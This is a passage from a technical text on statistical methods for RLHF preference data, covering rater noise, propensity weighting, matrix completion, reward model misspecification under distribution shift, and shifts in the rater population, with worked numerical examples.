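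Repeating queries after both short and long delays separates noise from change. If ratings have noise variance $\nu^2$ and the rater's view moves by $\Delta$ between them, the squared difference averages

$$2\nu^2+\Delta^2.$$

Over a short delay, $\Delta$ should be near zero if the rater doesn't remember the first answer. With $\nu=1$ and a change of 1 point, the average rises from 2 to 3. If the noise is normally distributed, detecting that rise takes about 100 repeated queries at each delay, which is feasible for a whole platform but not for one rater.

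Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, at least 20 items apart. For 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each, repeating 5 per cent adds $250 to the $5,000 cost. They estimate that a scheme that also tests different wordings would add 15 to 25 per cent, and a full study with delayed repeats and interviews over 50 per cent. But they also recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater to measure individual consistency, which at a rate of 5 per cent requires at least 300 items per person. The average PRISM participant gave 49 ratings, so 15 repeats would use up almost a third of them, and most Chatbot Arena visitors cast too few votes to repeat any.

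An "unsure" button requires fewer resources and directly identifies some cases where raters have no preference. The platform should record "unsure" as an answer, because dropping those cases would make the estimate describe only people with an opinion.

### Allowing for inconsistent raters

A model can also let raters differ in how reliably they choose. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, set the probability of preferring output $a$ to output $b$ at

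$$\sigma\big(c(x)\,[r(a)-r(b)]\big),$$

where $r$ is a reward function that all raters share and $c(x)$ is a measure of consistency that depends on facts about the rater. A value near zero means nearly random choices, and a negative value means that the rater tends to pick the worse output. Part of $c(x)$ must be known in advance, since doubling the rewards and halving $c$ would otherwise leave every probability unchanged. They estimate the two functions in turn and derive confidence intervals for the rewards.

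The model gives unreliable raters less influence without excluding them, but its guarantees assume independent data and one fixed reward. It can also misclassify a change in preference as noise. Someone who prefers A 73 per cent of the time in the first half of a study and 27 per cent in the second chooses A half the time overall, and would look like someone answering at random. Adding time on shift to $x$ could capture fatigue that makes choices more random, but not a change in what the rater wants.

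*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) adjusts how consistent the rater is assumed to be for each answer. A language model estimates how likely it is that the rater's choice reflects a known reasoning error, such as the gambler's fallacy, and training gives suspect choices less influence. This made the trained models less prone to such errors, even when three-quarters of the simulated labels favoured the biased answer. Those questions had correct answers, but many questions of taste don't. If half of the raters choose A on a question of taste and the language model halves the weight of their choices, A's weighted share falls to a third. Propensity weights cannot undo that shift, because it depends on the raters' answers, not on which questions the platform asked.

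## When outputs, prompts and the pool of raters change

The matrix completion bandit relies on the same rows and columns recurring. In the parking study, each block's 8 am hour recurred every weekday, but a language model may write a reply for one person and never produce the same text again. Raters also join, skip questions and leave. Estimates can therefore be wrong even if nobody's preferences change.

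### Replies that appear only once

In a table with free factors, the vector $v_j$ of a new reply can only be estimated from ratings of that reply. Before the first rating, $v_j$ doesn't appear in the squared error, so every value fits equally well. One rating from rater $i$ gives one equation, $Y\approx u_i^\top v_j$, for $r$ unknowns. Suppose there are two factors and a rater with the vector $(1,0)$ scores a new reply 2 points above the midpoint. The first entry of $v_j$ is then about 2, but the second could be anything, and so could the score from a rater with the vector $(0,1)$. Penalising large entries would set the second entry to 0, but without any evidence from ratings.

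Theorem 1 does not apply, for the same reason. With constant exploration, it requires the number of ratings $T$ to be at least $C\,r^3 d\log^2 d$, where $d$ is the larger dimension of the table. If every rating concerns a new reply, $d$ is at least $T$, so collecting more ratings never satisfies the condition.

A model that computes output features from the text avoids the problem, because it has no separate unknowns for each reply. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a common version, in which developers take fixed features from a pretrained language model and estimate only the weights of a new last layer. The guarantees assume the true reward is exactly linear in the features, so two replies with the same features must get the same score. If the features don't record whether a cited source exists, the last layer can't learn to penalise invented sources,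 however many ratings are collected.

Some estimates don't require good features. If a platform draws replies from one fixed version of a language model, it can use weighted residuals to get an unbiased estimate of a rater's average score for that version. A platform can also store a few hundred prompts with fixed replies and show them to many raters. The free table works for those replies, and comparing it with the feature-based scores would reveal some of what the features miss.

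### How training moves the outputs

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes how developers can repeat RLHF in rounds, collecting new comparisons and refitting the reward model each time. Every round of training changes the replies that the reward model scores. Liu, Shi and Sun point out in their statistical survey that the trained language model may favour replies that were rare or absent in the comparisons, so high accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't guarantee a good result.

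A reward model can rank the current language model's replies correctly and still misrank replies produced after further training. Suppose that a rater's score for a reply of $z$ hundred words is $4z-z^2$, which peaks at 200 words. The current language model writes replies of 50 to 150 words, with every length equally likely, and the reward model is a straight line in $z$. The best-fitting line has a slope of 2. It ranks every pair of current replies correctly, because the rater prefers longer replies in that range. Training then makes the replies longer. The line scores a 400-word reply 6 points above a 100-word one, but the rater would score it 3 points lower.

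An ordinary confidence interval wouldn't reveal the error. With 1,000 ratings of old replies and a noise standard deviation of 1, the 95 per cent interval for the 6-point difference runs from about 5.4 to 6.6. Inverse propensity weights don't help either, because the data contain no replies over 150 words.

Fresh ratings of replies of 250 to 350 words help, because the line that fits them best has a slope of $-2$, which correctly favours shorter replies. But a line fitted to equal numbers of old and new ratings has a slope of 0, which is wrong in both ranges. The platform would have to give the old ratings less weight, or add $z^2$ as a feature so that one curve fits both ranges.

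*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that unlimited data from the original language model would not solve the problem. A reward model fitted to old replies converges to the best approximation for those replies, but a different approximation is generally best once training has changed the language model. This is another case of misspecification bias, so it would disappear if the reward model could represent people's preferences exactly and the old replies varied enough to determine all its parameters.

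### Accuracy on later batches

Evidence from a deployed system suggests that the loss of accuracy can be large. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes improving a production chat model in rounds, each with a new batch of comparisons. On later batches, reward models correctly predicted (against 50 per cent for guessing) about 55 to 60 per cent of choices in static chat data and 50 to 55 per cent in interactive chat data. A reward model whose training data included the batch of 29 December 2024 scored 74.2 per cent on that batch's static data and 66.9 per cent on its interactive data.

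These figures don't isolate the effect of training on the outputs, because the prompts and raters may also have changed between batches. If the training data included the test comparisons, some of the improvement would be memorisation. Newer batches did little to improve accuracy on earlier ones, which *CharacterFlywheel* interprets as a sign that each batch contained fairly distinct preferences.

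Fresh comparisons can come from models closely related to the version in training, as well as from that version itself. Lambert notes that developers loosely call preference data "on-policy" when the outputs come from the current family of models, and that such data work better than popular datasets that pool outputs from many unrelated models. Li and colleagues cite Claude and Llama 2 as projects in which repeated collection considerably improved the model.

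### Reweighting old comparisons

New labels are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old ones. They multiply the penalty for a comparison of replies $y$ and $y'$ to prompt $x$ by

$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y'\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities that the original and current language models write each reply. The denominator is the pair's propensity. This is therefore inverse propensity weighting with a different target, namely the replies that the language model writes now.

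A language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so the weights always exist in theory, but in practice they can be very large. A difference of 1 per cent per token changes the probability of a 200-token reply by a factor of about 7.3, so a pair of such replies can have a weight of about 54. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the reward model's error is proportional to the largest weight and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight is 54, reaching the same bound therefore requires nearly 3,000 times as many comparisons as with equal weights.

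To reduce the variance, they limited large weights and flattened them by raising them to a small power, 0.001 in the language-model experiments. That exponent alone turns a weight of 54 into 1.004 and a weight of a million into 1.014, so the correction was weak except for replies whose probability had changed enormously.

In a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter language model, the method's summaries nevertheless beat the reference summaries 73.6 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for standard RLHF. A large reward model, rather than people, labelled the comparisons and judged the results.

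Much of the gain seems to come from penalising distance from the most recent version of the language model, whereas standard RLHF penalises distance from the original. In a test with one run per variant, standard training won 59.6 per cent of comparisons with the references. Changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5 per cent, and the full method reached 71.7 per cent, so about two-thirds of the improvement required no reweighting.

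### The bias from a wrong propensity

Weights also fail if the recorded propensities are wrong. Let $q$ be the true probability, given the record so far, that the next step produces a rating of a particular response in a particular cell, and let $\hat q$ be the probability that the platform recorded. Write $M$ for the true expected rating and $g$ for the current guess. The debiased value is $g$ plus, if the rating arrives, $(Y-g)/\hat q$. Its expected value is

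$$g+\frac{q}{\hat q}(M-g)=M+\left(\frac{q}{\hat q}-1\right)(M-g).$$

The bias is the ratio of the true propensity to the recorded one, minus 1, times the error of the guess (the true rating minus the guess). Suppose the true rating is 4, the guess is 3, and the platform records a propensity of 0.1 as 0.2. The bias is then $(0.5-1)\times1=-0.5$, so the estimate averages 3.5.

| True propensity | Recorded propensity | Average with a guess of 3 | Average with a guess of 0 |
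|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 5 | 8 |

A platform that is unsure of a propensity should prefer to overestimate it. Recording too high a value leaves some of the guess's error in place, or at worst all of it, whereas recording too low a value can make the correction overshoot by an unlimited amount.

Since the bias is a product, an accurate guess keeps it small even when the recorded propensity is wrong. If the platform records 0.12 instead of 0.1 and the guess is half a point too low, the bias is $-0.08$. The last column of the table corresponds to weighting the raw ratings without a guess, so it lacks this protection. The guesses come from a fit that uses the same wrong weights, but if the low-rank model is correct, moderate errors in the weights shouldn't stop the guesses from improving, and the bias should shrink as they do. If the model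 is wrong, the guesses keep some of their error and some bias remains.

### Raters who arrive unevenly, skip questions or leave

The probability $q$ is the product of three probabilities: that this rater arrives with this prompt, that the platform shows this response, and that the rater answers. The platform controls only the second.

Duan and colleagues' main estimator assumes that all cells are equally likely to come up. If a rater arrives twice as often as this assumes, the true propensity is twice the recorded one, and the correction overshoots by the full error of the guess. Counting each rater's visits greatly reduces this error. After 49 visits, the standard error of a rater's estimated arrival rate is about 14 per cent of the rate, so a guess that is off by half a point typically leads to a bias of around 0.07. Ratings from people who rarely visit still get large weights, so estimates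 for those raters remain imprecise.

When a rater leaves, the true probability of getting a rating from them drops to zero. If the platform keeps averaging as before, every later value for that rater is just the guess. If the rater leaves halfway through and the guess stays 1 point too low, the final estimate is half a point too low. The platform should average only over the period when the rater was active.

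Departures can also change the mix of raters. Suppose that half of 1,000 raters would give a system's replies 4 points and the other half 2, and that half of the dissatisfied raters leave. The average rating rises from 3 to 3.33, although nobody has changed their mind. Because each rater has a separate row, the platform can still get 3 by averaging over everyone who joined, if it estimated the rows of the 250 before they left.

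Skipped questions are harder to correct for. If raters answer half of the queries regardless of their opinion, the platform can include a factor of 1/2 in the propensity. But suppose a rater is equally likely to think a reply deserves 5 points or 1, and always answers when it deserves 5 but only half the time when it deserves 1. The recorded ratings then average 3.67 instead of 3, and propensity weights can't correct this, just as they couldn't in the earlier example of raters who disapproved and left.

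Without further assumptions, the data give only a range. The missing quarter of the ratings could all be 1s or all be 5s, so the true average lies between 3 and 4. Following up a random sample of the skipped queries would narrow this range. If the platform pays raters to answer a random fifth of the queries they skipped, and they answer every one, giving each of those answers a weight of 5 makes the estimate unbiased again.

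### Estimating propensities from what people rated

When users type their own prompts, or a log contains no propensities, the platform has to infer the propensities from which cells are filled and which are empty. Researchers have studied this problem in recommender systems for years under the name "missing not at random". Ma and Chen (2019) point out in *Missing Not at Random in Matrix Completion* that a vegan is unlikely to rate a restaurant that serves only meat. A missing rating can therefore be a sign of a low one, whereas most of the early theory of matrix completion assumed that every entry was equally likely to appear.

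By 2016, there were two main approaches. One modeled the ratings together with the chance that a person had encountered an item. The other, which Schnabel and colleagues used, estimated the propensities first and then weighted the ratings. The second approach needed extra data, either facts about users or items for logistic regression, or a small sample of ratings for randomly chosen items for naive Bayes.

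Ma and Chen use only the table. They replace every filled cell with 1 and every empty cell with 0 to get a complete table. They then assume that the probability of a 1 in cell $(i,j)$ is $\sigma(A_{ij})$, where $A$ is approximately low-rank, and fit $A$ by maximum likelihood with a limit on the sum of its singular values. They reason that a few traits also explain what people choose to rate. In two public datasets, on coats and films, blocks of similar users had rated blocks of similar items.

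For a table with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, they prove that the mean squared error of the estimated propensities is, with high probability, at most

$$4e\tau\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt m}+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

where $e\approx2.718$ and $\tau$ is the limit on the sum of singular values of $A$, divided by $\sqrt{mn}$. The error goes to zero as the table grows, but the bound is useless for very sparse data. If every cell has the same chance of being full as in PRISM, 1 in 1,396, every entry of $A$ is about $-7.24$ and $\tau$ must be at least 7.24. For 1,000 raters and 1,000 outputs, the bound is then about 5, when no estimate of a probability can have a squared error above 1. A second bound, on the error of the weighted loss, includes a factor of at least two million in this case. The method might still work better than the bounds guarantee.

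Ma and Chen's simulations with 200 users and 300 items show that more accurate propensities don't always lead to better estimates of the ratings. In one simulation, the mean squared error of the propensities was 0.0002 with logistic regression and 0.0150 with naive Bayes. Yet a standard low-rank method completed the table with an error of 0.159 using the logistic regression propensities, 0.144 using the naive Bayes ones, and 0.161 without weights. In the other simulation, naive Bayes weights raised the average error from 0.326 to 0.363. Across their experiments, the method based on the table alone typically did as well as logistic regression and naive Bayes, or better.

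Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cells removes the error that arises when every propensity is wrong by the same factor. If a platform has recorded every propensity at twice its true value, the weights and their sum are both half as large as they should be, so the error cancels. This self-normalised version usually has a lower variance but has a small bias.

Three conditions limit the use of estimated propensities for human feedback. Every probability has to be above zero, so the method can't estimate a rater's views on prompts that the rater would never type. This may not matter for a personal assistant, since the natural target is the average over prompts that the person does type. Each column also needs enough entries for the method to find a pattern, which rules out replies that only one person receives. Ma and Chen also assume that cells are filled independently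 of each other, but an adaptive platform chooses some of them based on earlier answers.

### A different population of raters

The people who supply the data may differ from the people who use the system. Lee and colleagues' paper on LoCo-RLHF, a low-rank contextual model, gives the example of a system that learns from college students and then serves preschool children. Suppose that students prefer a technical explanation by 1 point and children prefer a simple one by 2. If 90 per cent of the raters are students and the rest are children, the technical explanation is better by $0.9\times1-0.1\times2=0.7$ points on average. If 90 per cent of the users are children and the rest are students, it is worse by 1.7 points.

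LoCo-RLHF's score, $x^\top\Theta\phi$, depends on recorded facts $x$ about the rater, so a developer who knows the mix of $x$ among future users can average the scores over that mix instead of over the raters. The system can then give everyone the reply with the best average score, without knowing who each user is. If few raters were children, for example, the estimates of children's preferences may still be very uncertain.

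Lee and colleagues therefore choose replies pessimistically. They first fit the low-rank matrix $\Theta$ to find the main directions in which raters and replies vary. They rewrite the problem in those directions and drop the block of parameters that lies outside both sets, whose true values are products of two small errors. Let $z(x,a)$ be the resulting list of features for rater $x$ and reply $a$, let $\hat\theta$ be the fitted weights, and let $W$ measure how well the comparisons cover each direction. The policy picks the reply that maximises

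$$E_x\!\left[\hat\theta^\top z(x,a)-C\sqrt{z(x,a)^\top W^{-1}z(x,a)}\,\right],$$

where the average is over future users and $C$ sets the degree of caution. If two replies have estimated averages of 2.0 and 1.8 and uncertainty margins of 0.9 and 0.3, the policy chooses the second, because 1.5 is higher than 1.1.

They prove that the policy's shortfall from the best possible one is at most of order

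$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{(d_x+d_\phi)r+\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $d_x$ and $d_\phi$ are the numbers of rater and output features and $N$ is the number of comparisons. The coefficient $C^*$ measures how poorly the data cover the best replies for the new population. In the simplest case, where students and children have entirely separate preferences, cutting children's share of the comparisons from 50 per cent to 1 per cent means that the same bound for children requires 50 times as many comparisons. If no children took part, there is no guarantee at all.

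Lee and colleagues' simulations tested uneven coverage of replies, not a shift in population. In one setting with ten possible replies, about 70 per cent of comparisons involved the same pair, and each of the other eight pairs used made up 3.7 per cent. The simulations compared three methods: a pessimistic low-rank policy, an ordinary fit without the low-rank constraint, and a pessimistic version of that fit. All three did worse as the imbalance grew, but the pessimistic low-rank policy did best throughout and its lead widened.

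The policy also had the smallest shortfall on PersonalLLM, with 9,402 prompts for training and 1,000 for testing. When Lee and colleagues added irrelevant features, the policy's performance stayed stable while the other two methods got worse. But the experiment had no human raters. The features were the scores of ten reward models, the user characteristics were drawn at random from a uniform distribution, and a Bradley–Terry model with a low-rank $\Theta$ generated the choices. The way the data were generated therefore ensured that the features were adequate, and the test users came from the same population as the training users.

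Pessimism protects against uncertainty measured within the model, but not against the model being wrong. In the reply-length example, the straight line's confidence interval puts the 400-word reply at least 5.4 points ahead, so a pessimistic policy would still choose it. Lee and colleagues leave robustness to misspecification for future work. A pessimistic policy is also a poor way to collect data, because it avoids the replies whose rewards are most uncertain. A platform can use one to choose replies for most users, but it still needs random exploration to learn what new users want.
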